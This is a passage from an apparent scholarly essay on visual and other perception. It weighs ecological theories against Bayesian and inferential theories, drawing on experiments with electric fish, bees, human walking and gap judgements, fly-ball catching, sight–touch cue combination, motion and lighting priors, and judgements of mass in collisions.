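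Warren points out that perfect metal spheres are rare in African rivers, so the ratio is reliable in the fish's niche, but the fish do not depend on it rigidly. Schwarz and von der Emde (2001), in *Distance discrimination during active electrolocation in the weakly electric fish Gnathonemus petersii*, trained four fish to choose whichever of two gates had the more distant object behind it. The fish learned quickly, whatever the object's size, shape or conductivity, but they consistently judged hollow, water-filled cubes and spheres to be farther away than they were. These errors disappeared with more training, so the fish must have used something that distinguished the misleading objects from the others. Warren could say that they found a better variable, while an inferential theorist could say that they learned a rule about hollow objects.

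The electric sense also offers a simple case of recognition. Living things store electric charge in a way that stones and dead wood do not, and this distorts the shape of the fish's pulse. One class of receptor in the skin responds to the distortion, which makes prey stand out from its background. Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint about invented properties does not apply here, because researchers can measure the distortion in the water independently of how the fish responds.

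Nobody has found a comparable variable for shape. In *Mormyrid fish as models for investigating sensory‐motor integration*, Skeels, von der Emde and Burt de Perera (2023) review experiments in which the fish recognise three-dimensional shapes, and conclude that researchers have struggled to trace this ability to any known feature of a single electric image. The fish may be using a series of images, since they swim back and forth beside an unfamiliar object and sweep their tails past it. *Weakly electric fish use self-generated motion to discriminate object shape* supports this idea. Movement also helps with distance, because a single receptor that registers how the shadow changes as the fish swims past can supply a less ambiguous version of the slope-to-amplitude ratio than the static one. Finding a variable for distance gives researchers a reason to look for one that specifies shape, but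 it doesn't show that one exists.

### Depth and balance in people

People can also perceive depth from their own movement. In the late 1970s, Rogers and a student, Maureen Graham, tested whether people can use the motion of near things relative to distant ones. Observers looked with one eye at a screen of random dots, which looked flat while they kept still. When they moved their heads from side to side, the apparatus shifted the dots as if they lay on a corrugated surface, and the observers saw that surface vividly in depth. No single view showed the surface, so the observers must have used the motion.

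Irvin Rock showed moving observers nine separate discs at three different depths, all with the same visual angle. The observers could not reliably judge which discs were nearer, and Rock concluded in 1984 that motion parallax is not a cue to depth by itself. His results may differ from Rogers and Graham's because he used isolated objects, while they simulated a continuous surface, as Gibson would have advised.

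Even with surfaces, people use the motion imperfectly. The relative motion that a bump of a given depth produces falls with the square of its distance, so doubling the distance cuts it to a quarter. Hiroshi Ono and colleagues found that observers only partly allowed for distance. When the simulated surface was far away, it seemed to turn as they moved their heads. Some error is to be expected from the geometry, because flow alone does not give absolute scale.

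Researchers sometimes have to infer what visual information an animal uses from how it moves. In *Distance estimation from monocular cues in an ethological visuomotor task* (2022), mice judged distance accurately with one eye covered, and bobbed their heads more often than with both eyes open. These movements were large enough to provide information about distance, but that does not prove the mice used it. Unlike gerbils and rats, the mice did not bob more for wider gaps. The mice whose bobbing changed least also lowered their heads most, perhaps to compare two separate views.

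David Lee and colleagues changed optic flow by building a room that could swing. Its three walls and ceiling hung from above and moved a few centimetres while a person stood inside on the fixed floor. People swayed in time with the room without noticing, and Lee described them as "hooked like puppets". In another experiment, people took a couple of steps forward while the room moved forward twice as far. When someone stepped forward half a metre, the front wall ended up half a metre farther away, as if they had stepped backwards. People felt themselves moving backwards, although signals from their muscles and inner ears indicated the opposite.

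The room shows that flow can control balance, but it probably exaggerates how much flow controls it in ordinary life. Rogers notes that the room's front wall was only 30 cm from the observer. With a wall 3 m away, the same sway would produce about a tenth as much optical motion.

### Balancing the walls of a corridor

The biologist Mandyam Srinivasan noticed that honeybees enter the hive through the middle of the entrance hole. The flow equation suggests how they could do this without measuring distances. For a point directly to one side, the image speed is the bee's speed divided by the point's distance, so the images of a corridor's two stationary walls move equally fast only when the bee is midway between them.

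Srinivasan's group flew bees down a corridor with vertical stripes on the walls, and moved the stripes on one side. If a bee flies at 30 cm per second down a corridor 12 cm wide, and the stripes on the left come towards it at 15 cm per second, the image speeds are 45 divided by the distance to the left wall and 30 divided by the distance to the right. These are equal when the bee is 7.2 cm from the left wall and 4.8 cm from the right. The bees moved away from the wall whose image moved faster, to the point where the image speeds matched, whereas bees that measured the real distances would have stayed in the middle.

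According to *Honeybee Navigation En Route to the Goal* (1996), bees also use image speed to control how fast they fly. They hold the average image speed constant, so they slow down where a tunnel narrows. They judge how far they have flown by adding up the image motion along the way.

Andrew Duchon and Warren built the balancing rule into a mobile robot. An obstacle close on the left produces fast image motion on that side, so the robot steers to the right. The robot avoids obstacles well, which shows that a machine can do so without working out their distance. The flow equation implies that the rule has weaknesses. It would steer the robot towards a blank wall, because the wall produces no measurable image motion. It would also respond weakly to an obstacle straight ahead, because image motion is slow near the focus of expansion.

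When Duchon and Warren asked people to walk on a treadmill through a virtual hallway, the walkers also moved away from the wall with the faster pattern. Warren writes that they "behaved just like honeybees", but the detailed results suggest a looser resemblance. In *A Visual Equalization Strategy for Locomotor Control* (2002), the best description of people's steering combined several variables. Splay angles, the angles between the lower edges of the walls and the vertical in the walker's view, had the largest weight, 0.62. Balancing the speed of flow had a weight of 0.27, and balancing the visual angles of the texture on the walls had a weight of only 0.03.

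Splay angles can be seen without moving. The tangent of each angle is the sideways distance to the wall divided by eye height. In a hallway 2 m wide, a person with an eye height of 1.6 m who stands 20 cm to the right of the middle sees a splay angle of about 37 degrees on the left and 27 degrees on the right. Animals that walk on the ground can use this variable, but it would be less useful to a bee whose height keeps changing. Instead of balancing flow, bees sometimes follow one wall by holding its image speed constant. Which rule they adopt depends on where they are and where their goal lies, so an account of their flight has to explain how they choose a rule as well as how they follow it.

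### Shoulders and gaps

An animal can steer through the middle of a gap only if the gap is wide enough for its body. Warren and Suzanne Whang (1987), in *Visual guidance of walking through apertures*, studied how people see whether they will fit.

In the first experiment, small and large adults walked naturally through openings from 35 to 70 cm wide. People turned their shoulders to pass through the narrower openings, and large people began turning at wider openings than small people did. When Warren and Whang divided the width of each opening by the person's shoulder width, the difference disappeared, and both groups began to turn when the opening was about 1.3 times as wide as their shoulders. Someone with shoulders 40 cm wide would turn at openings narrower than about 52 cm, a margin that leaves some room for the body's sway.

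In the second experiment, people only judged whether they could walk straight through without turning. Some stood 5 m from the opening and looked with one eye through a screen that limited their view. Others used both eyes while walking from 7 m away to 5 m. Their judgements switched from impassable to passable at 1.16 shoulder widths in both groups and under both viewing conditions. That is about 46 cm for the person with 40 cm shoulders, who would therefore call a 48 cm gap passable but turn sideways to walk through it. Warren suggests that the instructions account for the difference, since people who walk naturally may turn to be safe even when they would fit.

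These two experiments show that people judge gaps relative to their bodies, but they don't show which information people use. The third experiment tested the horizon ratio, which gives the width of a gap in eye heights. Since shoulder width is about a quarter of eye height, a limit of 1.16 shoulder widths is about 0.29 eye heights. Without telling the observers, Warren and Whang raised a false floor behind the viewing screen. The floor under the gap then appeared closer to eye level, which increased the ratio and should have made narrower gaps look passable.

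The observers' limit did shift to narrower gaps. It was 0.29 of the eye's height above the false floor, compared with 0.28 of eye height when the floor was flat. For example, an observer with an eye height of 160 cm would normally need a gap of 46.4 cm. With a false floor 20 cm high, the effective eye height would be 140 cm and a gap of 40.6 cm would look passable. Neither the observer's shoulders nor the gaps have changed, so the shift must come from the optical relation to the floor.

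An inferential theory can make the same prediction. Suppose the visual system first infers the distance of the gap from the angle down to its foot, assuming that the floor is 160 cm below the eye. If the gap is really 5 m away, the false floor makes it seem 5.71 m away. Combining this distance with the visual angle makes a 40.6 cm gap seem 46.4 cm wide, which is the same result as the ratio gives. To separate the two accounts, an experimenter would have to change the distance people see without changing the ratio. If passability judgements depended on an inferred distance, they should then change.

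The ratio also has to be matched to the observer's body. Eye height can stand in for shoulder width only because the two have a fairly constant relation in one person. If that person puts on a bulky backpack, the same ratio no longer marks the narrowest gap they can fit through. Warren says that people then have to recalibrate the information to what they can do. They must retain the result from one gap to the next, though not necessarily as a belief about their width.

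A person can also see that there is room to walk between two objects without knowing whether they are doorposts, trees or parked cars. The horizon ratio is useful for walking between them, but it is the same for all three, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

### Bees that turn sideways

Sridhar Ravi and colleagues found a similar pattern in bumblebees. A bee's body is only half as long as its wingspan, so it can get through a narrow gap by flying sideways. Bees of all sizes began to turn when the gap was about twice their wingspan, so larger bees began to turn at wider gaps. When the gap was narrower than that, they touched the edges more often. Budgerigars, which cannot easily fly sideways, fold their wings when a gap is close to their wingspan.

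As the gap narrowed from about two wingspans to less than one, the average number of side-to-side passes a bee made in front of it rose from two to ten, and the time spent on them rose from less than a second to four seconds. The extra scanning fits Warren's proposal that bees get the width from optic flow combined with signals from the neck, but it is weaker evidence than the false floor because the flow was not changed independently of the real width. A better test would move the edges of the gap slightly as the bee moves, so that the flow specified a false width. If the bee turned to suit that width, it would be using the flow.

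### Walking with displaced flow

Gibson proposed that people steer by keeping the focus of expansion on the place they want to reach. A simpler proposal is that they see the target's direction relative to their body and walk that way. In normal conditions, both rules lead straight to the target.

Simon Rushton and colleagues tested the two rules against each other in 1998 using prism glasses, which shift the whole view to one side. Because the target and the focus of expansion shift together, someone who keeps the focus on the target will still walk straight to it, but someone who walks towards where the target appears will set off in the wrong direction and keep having to turn. People walked along curved paths, and the researchers concluded that walking depends on the perceived location of the target rather than on optic flow.

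Warren and colleagues (2001), in *Optic flow is used to control human walking*, used virtual reality to separate the rules in another way. People walked freely in a headset while the computer moved the scene as if they were travelling 10 degrees to the left or right of their actual direction. A walker who puts the focus of expansion on the target will follow a straight path through the virtual scene, while one who steps towards the target's current position will always travel 10 degrees off course. As the distance to the target shrinks from 10 m to 1 m, this second walker's course turns through tan 10° × ln 10 radians, or about 23 degrees.

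With only a target visible in the dark, people followed the curved path that the direction rule predicts. This also counts against the idea that they steered only to stop the target drifting sideways, which would have made the path straight. The paths became straighter as the researchers added textured surfaces, and were straightest in a forest of poles. There, near poles moved across the view faster than distant ones, which gives good information about heading. Warren concludes that people use both rules and rely more on flow when more of it is available.

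The straight paths might instead be the result of adaptation. In a follow-up that Brown University's news office (2007) described, Bruggeman and Warren measured how quickly people adapted to a displaced direction of travel. People walked straight to a doorway after three tries on average when they had optic flow, but needed twenty with a lone target. Flow can therefore retrain the link between where a target appears and which way to walk, so people could walk a straight path after several tries while still following the direction rule. The first few steps of the first try are better evidence of whether people steer by flow, because they have had little time to adapt.

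Later studies have produced conflicting results. Julie Harris and William Bonas reported in 2002 that optic flow and scene structure do not always contribute to walking, while Warren counts a prism study by M. G. Harris and G. Carré among those that favour flow. Warren adds that recent research confirms that the balance between the rules depends on how much flow there is. This seems the most reasonable conclusion, and it means that Gibson was right that people can use flow but wrong if he thought they always need it.

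### Catching a fly ball

On one theory, a baseball outfielder catches a high ball by watching the start of its flight, using an internal model of how balls move to predict where it will land, and running there. The fielder could also reach the right place without predicting where it will land, by reacting to how the ball's image moves.

Suppose a ball leaves the bat with an upward speed of 20 m per second and an equal horizontal speed towards the fielder. Without air resistance, it will land about 82 m away. If the fielder's eye is at the height from which the ball starts, the tangent of the ball's angle above the horizontal is its height divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. The table gives this tangent for fielders standing still in three places.

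| Time after hit | 10 m too close to the batter | At the landing point | 10 m too far back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.292 | 0.245 | 0.211 |
| 2 seconds | 0.645 | 0.490 | 0.395 |
| 3 seconds | 1.367 | 0.735 | 0.503 |

At the landing point, the tangent grows by 0.245 every second. Its growth speeds up if the fielder is too close and slows down if the fielder is too far back. So the fielder can run backwards when the image accelerates upwards and forwards when it decelerates. This strategy, known as optical acceleration cancellation, does not require the flight to be a parabola. If the tangent keeps growing steadily, it stays above zero as the ball's height falls to zero, which is possible only if the horizontal distance also falls to zero. The fielder then meets the ball, if the fielder can run fast enough.

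In *Catching fly balls in virtual reality* (2009), Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and Warren compared this strategy, optical acceleration cancellation, with prediction and with a third theory, that fielders run to keep the ball's image moving in a straight line. All three theories predict successful catches and similar running paths for an ordinary ball, so they changed the vertical motion of virtual balls in mid-flight. The fielders' running matched optical acceleration cancellation and conflicted with the other two theories.

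The experiment is strong evidence against the theory that a fielder computes a landing point early and runs to it. It is weaker evidence against the theory that a fielder makes a new prediction every fraction of a second, because such a fielder would also react to the change. But this second theory adds an internal model of the ball's flight to explain behavior that a reaction to the image already explains. The added model would be justified if fielders ran correctly after losing sight of the ball, or adjusted to a change before they could see it.

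### Prediction inside a fish

Evidence from other kinds of chase favours internal prediction. *Fish couple forecasting with feedback control to chase and capture moving prey* (2024) compares models with the paths of hunting fish, and finds the best support for a model in which the fish forecasts the prey's movement and its own separately. If a fish swims at 20 cm per second and the distance to its prey shrinks by 5 cm per second, the prey must be fleeing at 15 cm per second. To work this out, the fish has to subtract the effect of its own movement from what it sees. The proposed forecasts would also compensate for the delay between a change in the scene and the fish's response.

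In theories of movement, a forward model predicts the sensory effects of a motor command, and an inverse model finds the command that would produce a desired result. Mangalam (2025), in *The illusion of internal models in biological movement*, argues that animals have neither. Mangalam writes that nobody observes such models directly, so researchers infer them from behaviour, and that a model with enough adjustable parts can fit any behaviour. Supporters also use "internal model" for a metaphor, a mathematical tool and a real mechanism in the brain, and can switch between these meanings when the evidence goes against them. Mangalam thinks movement arises from the continuous interaction of body, nervous system and environment, with no need for an internal simulation.

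The objection about fitting applies to the hunting fish, since that evidence comes from their paths. It is less convincing for *Gnathonemus petersii* and its relatives, because researchers have recorded a prediction in the brain. These fish have a second electric sense, which detects the weak electric fields that prey give off. Each of the fish's own pulses disturbs the receptors of this sense for about a tenth of a second, which could mask the signals from prey.

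Fukutomi and Carlson's *A History of Corollary Discharge* (2020) describes how Curtis Bell investigated the problem. Bell paralysed fish with curare, which stopped the electric organ from firing although the brain kept sending the command to fire. He delivered an artificial pulse with each command and recorded from cells in the hindbrain. The pulse caused a long, complicated response at first, but a much smaller one after many repetitions. When Bell stopped the pulses, the command alone produced roughly the opposite of the original response. The cells had been receiving a "negative image" of the expected input, which cancelled the input when it came.

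Fish seem to benefit from this cancellation. Enikolopov, Abbott and Sawtell (2018), in *Internally Generated Predictions Enhance Neural and Behavioral Detection of Sensory Stimuli*, found that negative images improved the detection of prey-like signals, both in the cells' responses and in the fish's behaviour. Disrupting the changes in cell connections that let the fish learn worsened detection on both measures. Avner Wallach and Nathaniel Sawtell have also recorded from fish swimming freely around an object, according to Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, so the evidence does not come only from paralysed animals.

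The learned prediction also works outside the conditions in which the fish acquired it. A fish gives off pulses slowly at rest and much faster when exploring or hunting. *Generalization of learned responses in the mormyrid electrosensory lobe* (2019) shows that cancellation learned at a low pulse rate carries over when the rate rises abruptly. This resembles the transfer that would distinguish a reusable prior from a set of separate habits. However, the study tested only one kind of change, and the prediction concerns the fish's own pulses rather than objects in the river.

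Similarly, when people tap one finger with another, the tap feels weaker than the same tap from an outside source. *Attenuation of Self-Generated Tactile Sensations Is Predictive, not Postdictive* attributes this to a prediction made before contact rather than a reinterpretation afterwards, and compares it with the cancellation in electric fish.

Mangalam could accept the recordings and still deny that the negative image represents anything, because adjustable connections produce it and the fish need not know what a pulse is. That would be a fair reply to the claim that the fish reasons about its pulses, but Mangalam would have to give up the stronger claim that predictive mechanisms are an illusion. The circuit learns what input will follow a command and supplies the opposite of that input in advance, which is what a forward model does.

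The slope-to-amplitude ratio is still useful to the fish, but the fish seems to need internal processing to use such a variable reliably. Bending the body distorts the electric field as an object does, and Skeels and colleagues describe the signal that accompanies each command as a prerequisite for exploring an object's shape. Without a way to cancel the effects of its own movements, a fish that swept its tail past a stone would detect a change in voltage but could not tell how much of it the stone caused.

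## Experiments that set assumptions against specifying information

Raising a floor or displacing the optic flow can show which pattern people use, but both theories can often predict the result. Their predictions differ more when an experimenter degrades the information. If perception relies on prior knowledge, people's judgements should then shift towards what is usual in the world, by an amount that Bayes' rule can predict. Warren's theory makes no such prediction when no pattern specifies the answer.

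### When sight and touch disagree

In 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks had four people judge the height of a virtual ridge by looking at it, by gripping it between finger and thumb, or by doing both. A mirror showed the ridge in stereoscopic depth, and two motorised devices pushed back against the finger and thumb where its edges should have been. To make sight less reliable, Ernst and Banks scattered the picture's dots in depth.

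They first measured the smallest difference in height that people could reliably detect with each sense alone. For a ridge 55 mm high, it was about 4.7 mm by touch. By sight it was 2.2 mm when the picture was clear and 11 mm when it was noisiest. If the errors of the two senses are independent, the most precise estimate is an average that gives more weight to the more reliable sense. With thresholds T_V for vision and T_H for touch, the weight for vision is

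w_V = T_H² / (T_V² + T_H²).

The predicted weight on vision is 0.82 for the clear picture and 0.15 for the noisiest one. Ernst and Banks then made the two senses disagree by up to 6 mm, which none of the participants noticed. A ridge that was 58 mm high to the eye and 52 mm to the hand should seem about 56.9 mm high with the clear picture and 52.9 mm with the noisiest. People's judgements shifted much as the formula predicts. Their thresholds with both senses together were also close to the predicted values, which were lower than the thresholds for either sense alone. The noise changed unpredictably from trial to trial, so people must have adjusted the weights within the one second that each ridge was presented.

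The result is good evidence that people take reliability into account, but not that they use prior knowledge of the world. The model gives every height the same prior probability, so its estimate depends only on the two measurements and their reliability. An ecological theorist can also say that a ridge's seen and felt heights always match outside a laboratory, and that perceivers are tuned to the pattern across both senses. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) note that experiments found people combined sight and touch nearly optimally when the seen and felt objects were in the same place, where the two senses normally respond to a single object.

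Ernst and Banks thought the brain could weight sight and touch without calculating the weights. In their hypothetical network, one group of cells is tuned to seen heights and another to felt heights. The peak of activity in the first group is narrow when the picture is clear and broad when it is noisy. If later cells multiply the two patterns of activity, the combined peak falls closer to the narrower one. The network would therefore weight the senses correctly even though no part of it represents how reliable either sense is.

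### A preference for slow motion

*Motion illusions as optimal percepts* (Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson, 2002) proposes an explanation of motion illusions that requires a prior. The explanation starts from the fact that the motion of a single edge is ambiguous. If someone slides a long ruler along its own length behind a small hole, nothing visible changes. Only movement at right angles to the edge alters the view, so the motion of one edge fits infinitely many velocities. Combining the motions of two edges at different angles leaves only one possible velocity.

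People nonetheless misperceive the motion of some shapes with edges at two angles. A thin, slanted rhombus moving horizontally appears to move horizontally when it contrasts strongly with its background, but diagonally when it is faint. A fat rhombus appears to move horizontally in both cases. Older theories explained such results by supposing that vision switches between averaging the motions of the edges and finding the one velocity that fits them all.

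Weiss and colleagues replaced the rules with two assumptions: measurements of the image are noisy, and slow motions are more common than fast ones. For a single set of stripes moving at speed v, the most probable speed is

v* = v × E / (E + k),

where E is proportional to the square of the contrast, and k is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the prior. If E is four times k, the stripes should appear to move at 80 per cent of their true speed. Halving the contrast cuts E to a quarter, and the apparent speed drops to 50 per cent. People do generally see faint stripes as slower, which may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog.

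The same calculation explains the rhombus. Suppose one pair of sides faces 35 degrees below the horizontal and the other pair 55 degrees. A diagonal motion at seven-tenths of the true speed would look almost the same as the true motion along both pairs of sides, so it is a good candidate when measurements are poor. If E is 100 times k for each pair, the predicted direction is 4 degrees from horizontal. At a tenth of the contrast, the predicted direction is 40 degrees from horizontal. If the sides face 5 and 85 degrees below the horizontal instead, the low-contrast shape should appear just 5 degrees off course, because no slower motion fits both pairs well.

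Weiss and colleagues showed three people a range of faint rhombuses from thin to fat, and the directions they reported closely matched the model's predictions. The model has one adjustable number, k, and no value of k would make it predict more accurate judgments for thin rhombuses than for fat ones. The model also matched the main effects in six older sets of data. But Weiss and colleagues adjusted k by hand for each experiment, and the model correctly predicted how apparent speed varies with contrast only after they added a step that changes how contrast enters the calculation. They acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for either assumption. In lecture slides, Simoncelli (2006) listed "unknown likelihood" and "unknown prior" as drawbacks of the model.

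Later researchers estimated the prior from people's judgements instead of assuming its shape. Seriès and Seitz (2013) report in *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* that these estimates gave fast motions a higher probability than a bell curve does, and varied considerably between people. The estimates are hard to check against the world because the speeds of images on the retina depend on how people move their eyes, heads and bodies.

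Predicting an illusion from a regularity in the environment is a more convincing test than fitting a prior after the fact. When people move forward, most things at the edge of their view stream outwards. If the prior comes from experience, it should favour outward motion there rather than no motion. Seriès and Seitz describe an experiment that confirmed this. Still patterns at the edge of the view often appeared to drift outwards, and patterns moving inwards at up to 7 degrees per second could appear still. The result also fits Warren's view that visual systems adapt to the regularities of optic flow.

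Favela and Chemero reply to the general problem of illusions by arguing that many require unnatural conditions, such as a picture seen by someone who may not move. A faint outline on a screen certainly offers less information than a textured object in daylight. Their reply fits less well when drivers underestimate their speed in fog, because fog is natural and the drivers are moving. Greif (2019), in *Affording Illusions?*, argues instead that some illusions help an animal to perceive correctly what it can do, but the drivers' error seems unlikely to be one of them.

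The ecological theorist would do better to question what k represents. In the model, k stands partly for the belief that slow motion is common. In a nervous system, it could be a constant in a circuit that divides one signal by another, where it would also prevent division by zero when there is no contrast. The circuit would produce the same illusions whether or not k represented a belief.

### Teaching people that the light has moved

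A disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom usually looks like a bump, and the same disc upside down looks like a dent. Both impressions are correct if the light comes from above. In *Re-learning the light source prior*, Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004) tested whether touch could change the assumption that it does. People looked with one eye at shaded discs turned to different angles and reported which were bumps. Their answers implied a light that was roughly overhead. They then touched the discs, whose felt shapes fitted a light 30 degrees to one side of the direction they had assumed. When they judged the discs by sight alone again, their answers implied a light direction that had shifted towards the trained one.

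The training also affected people's judgments of how light or dark a surface looked, a task they had not been trained on. Such transfer distinguishes a reusable prior from a habit attached to one set of pictures, and it is the best evidence in this group of experiments that something inside the perceiver functions as a prior.

The shift can be small and depend on context. In *Learning different light prior distributions for different contexts*, people trained under coloured light learned within a few hours to shift their assumed light direction by 10 degrees when the scene was green, but still assumed roughly overhead light when it was red.

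Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010), in *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, examined what makes people learn. Eleven people felt the discs while looking with one eye, and another eleven felt them while looking with both eyes, so that the difference between the two views also gave the shape. The second group learned significantly less, despite having more information. Ten more people never touched anything, and saw the discs in stereoscopic depth only at moments when someone in the first group had been touching them. They learned as much as the first group. The researchers concluded that people learn when they first see a shape wrongly and then have to correct it. The learning was still measurable during the following week, even though everyday light presumably still came mostly from above.

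An ecological theorist can cite the group that learned least as support. With both eyes open, people saw the true shapes at once, and their assumption about the light no longer mattered. Outside the laboratory, people usually have other information of this kind, including information about the light itself. Proulx (2014), in *The perception of shape from shading in a new light*, found that a real lamp beside a flat picture influenced whether the picture's shapes looked raised or hollow, even when something blocked the lamp's light from reaching it.

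Other results count against a single stored belief about light. In *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior*, training changed how people judged shape but not how the assumed light direction affected their search for a disc among others. *Distinct processes of lighting priors for lightness and 3-D shape perception* reports that judgements of shape and of lightness imply different light directions in the same people. *Visual Effects of Haptic Feedback Are Large but Local* found that touch altered the apparent slant of surfaces only briefly, and suggests that it probably changed no prior. That interpretation is less plausible for shading, given the retention over a week. Together, the experiments favour assumptions that carry over to some new tasks but not all.

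The retraining experiments also leave open what kind of thing carries over. *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate* distinguishes whether the light-from-above prior can change from whether it is a basic piece of represented knowledge about lighting. Retraining answers only the first question, since a general learning mechanism could produce the prior without starting with any such knowledge.

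### Which ball is heavier?

In the experiments on shading and faint motion, the information was ambiguous or weak. Collisions are a harder test for the ecological theory because the motion specifies the answer exactly. Let balls A and B have masses m_A and m_B, velocities u_A and u_B before they collide, and velocities v_A and v_B afterwards. Momentum is conserved, so

m_A u_A + m_B u_B = m_A v_A + m_B v_B.

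Putting the terms for each ball on one side gives

m_A / m_B = (v_B − u_B) / (u_A − v_A).

If object A slows from 3 to 1 metres per second when it hits object B, and B goes from rest to 4, B's velocity changes twice as much as A's, so A is twice as heavy. An observer running alongside at 2 metres per second sees different velocities but the same changes, and so the same mass ratio. In 1977, Runeson predicted that people would see relative mass in collisions. Runeson and Gunilla Frykholm later called the general idea the kinematic specification of dynamics, which holds that people can directly perceive hidden properties such as mass when the motions of things are enough to specify them.

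Gilden and Proffitt (1989), in *Understanding Collision Dynamics*, proposed that people instead use two rough rules: the ball that moves faster after the collision is lighter, and a ball that bounces back is lighter than the one it hit. The table applies these rules to three head-on collisions in which B starts at rest and no energy is lost. A negative velocity means A bounces back.

| Masses of A and B | Velocity of A, before and after | Velocity of B after | Mass ratio from the formula | "Faster is lighter" | "Bouncing back is lighter" |
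|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 3, then 1 | 4 | 4/2 = 2 | Right | Does not apply |
| 3 and 4 | 7, then −1 | 6 | 6/8 = 0.75 | Wrong | Right |
| 1 and 4 | 5, then −3 | 2 | 2/8 = 0.25 | Right | Right |

In collisions of this kind, the speed rule fails only when the struck ball is heavier than the incoming one but less than three times as heavy. James Todd and William Warren, who defends the Information Hypothesis, had found a similar pattern in 1982. People reliably picked the heavier ball when it hit the lighter one, but when the lighter ball hit the heavier one, they did better the more the masses differed.

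Gilden and Proffitt used glancing collisions, in which the balls leave at different angles. These offer a way to find the mass ratio without seeing the incoming ball before the impact. Nothing moves sideways before the impact, so the balls' sideways momenta must be equal and opposite afterwards. In one of their collisions, the incoming ball left at 28 degrees to its original path with a speed of 4.6, and the struck ball left on the other side at 20 degrees with a speed of 12.5. The ratio of the incoming ball's mass to the struck ball's is therefore (12.5 × sin 20°)/(4.6 × sin 28°), or about 2.

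Twenty-four students watched such collisions on a screen and said which ball was heavier. In half of the trials, a shaded area hid the incoming ball until impact. When the incoming ball was heavier, the students were right 87 per cent of the time if they could see it coming and 94 per cent if they could not. When it was lighter, they were right 60 per cent of the time if they could see it coming and 42 per cent if they could not. Guessing would have made them right half the time, so the 42 per cent suggests that something misled them, possibly the speed of the struck ball, which moved off faster than the incoming ball although it was heavier.

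In another experiment, twelve students judged relative mass in collisions that Gilden and Proffitt had sorted by how striking the speeds and angles were. The students were right 83 per cent of the time when only the speed or only the angle was striking and the rule for that feature gave the correct answer. They were right only 62 per cent of the time when a heavy ball shot away and a light one bounced back, so that two striking features suggested opposite answers. If the students had been detecting the mass ratio itself, these features should not have affected their accuracy.

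In *Heuristic judgment of mass ratio in two-body collisions* (1994), Gilden and Proffitt reanalysed, collision by collision, data that Runeson and Dankert Vedeler had collected in 1993, and found that the two rules explained the basic pattern. Runeson's side pointed out that simple cues such as exit speed are poorly correlated with mass ratio across the whole range of collisions, so people who relied on them could never become very good at the task.

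*Visual perception of dynamic properties* (Runeson, Juslin and Olsson, 2000) addresses this question of competence by distinguishing an inferential mode, in which people infer the answer from cues, from a perceptual mode, in which they directly perceive a pattern that specifies it. Beginners may start in the inferential mode and switch to the perceptual one with practice. Gilden and Proffitt's students judged 12 practice collisions before the test began, so on this account they were probably still beginners.

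The 2001 experiment by Jacobs, Runeson and Claire Michaels fits the idea that practice changes which variables people use, since some observers moved from a weak variable to the specifying one when feedback showed that the weak one failed. Jacobs and Michaels later suggested that learners can move gradually through a continuous range of variables, guided by information about how they are doing, and that perception remains direct throughout. An inferential theorist can describe the same improvement as learning a better rule. Neither description explains the observers who kept using a poor variable because it worked well enough.

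Hecht (2000) uses the collision research to argue that direct perception is "too vague to be tested empirically". This criticism seems too strong for Runeson's original prediction, which was clear and turned out to be wrong about untrained people. It is fairer when applied to the competence-based account, because any failure could mean that the observer needed more practice. Defenders of that account could answer the criticism by stating in advance how much practice is enough and which errors should then disappear.

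### The right physics with noisy measurements

Adam Sanborn, Vikash Mansinghka and Thomas Griffiths offered a Bayesian alternative in 2013. In their model, people know how momentum works but see velocities imprecisely, and they combine what they see with prior expectations to find the most probable masses. Errors that seem to come from rough rules can then result from applying correct physics to imprecise velocity estimates.

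The collision between masses of 3 and 4 shows how this could happen. The true velocities give a ratio of 6/8, so the struck ball is heavier. If an observer underestimates the incoming speed by 30 per cent, seeing 4.9 instead of 7, but sees everything else correctly, the formula gives 6/5.9, or 1.02, and the struck ball appears slightly lighter. In the first collision in the table, the same mistake would make the heavier ball appear even heavier, so the observer would still correctly judge which ball is heavier. An observer who tends to underestimate the incoming speed will therefore make errors in much the same collisions as someone who thinks that faster balls are lighter.

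This model attributes more internal knowledge to people than any other account of collisions, since it assumes they reason with the laws of motion. Unlike a list of rules, it explains why people make certain errors and not others, and it can apply the same principles to other judgements, such as whether one ball caused another to move. An experiment could test between the two by making the velocities easier to perceive accurately, for example with larger and slower displays. The errors should shrink if noise causes them, but persist if people simply believe that faster balls are lighter.

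### Depth without probabilities

In the psychologist Fulvio Domini's theory of depth perception, each source of depth information, such as the texture of a surface or the difference between the two eyes' views, produces a signal that increases with real depth in a fixed way. Vision combines these signals by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The theory involves neither probabilities nor accurate pickup of depth.

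Suppose that a bump 30 mm deep looks 18 mm deep from the difference between the eyes' views alone and 24 mm deep from texture alone. A weighted average must lie between 18 and 24 mm. Domini's rule gives √(18² + 24²), or 30 mm, so the bump should look deeper with both sources than with either alone. In 2023, Jovan Kemp, Evan Cesanek and Domini reported that surfaces did look deeper when displays combined texture and binocular information. A Bayesian can answer that a display with only one source also contains signs that the screen is flat, and that adding a second source reduces their influence. Kemp and colleagues tested this explanation and found that Domini's rule fitted better.

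The rule also explains why people detect smaller differences in depth with two sources than with one. If the smallest change in apparent depth that people can notice is 1 mm, the bump's real depth must change by 1.67 mm when they use the eyes' views alone, 1.25 mm when they use texture alone, and 1 mm when they use both. Ernst and Banks's formula also predicts 1 mm for both sources from the two single-source thresholds. A rule that does not track reliability can therefore produce the improvement in precision that people often treat as a sign of probabilistic reasoning.

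Domini agrees with Warren that vision need not estimate probabilities, but disagrees that successful perception depends on information specifying true depth. Errors in action can also change how sources of depth information combine. Cesanek, Taylor and Domini (2021), in *Persistent grasping errors produce depth cue reweighting in perception*, studied how repeatedly reaching for objects that turn out larger or smaller than expected changes how much each source contributes to the shape people see.

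*Depth perception changes following adaptation to cue-dependent invariants* (2025) discusses an earlier experiment in which people turned a handle while watching a cylinder of dots that could appear to rotate either way. The handle had no effect on the display, and turning it affected how stable the apparent rotation was only when the movement matched what they saw. The dots were equally ambiguous throughout, so the difference must have come from the perceiver's own activity. Ecological theorists have long said that perceiving includes such activity, but here it added no information about which way the dots were moving.

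### What a good Bayesian fit shows

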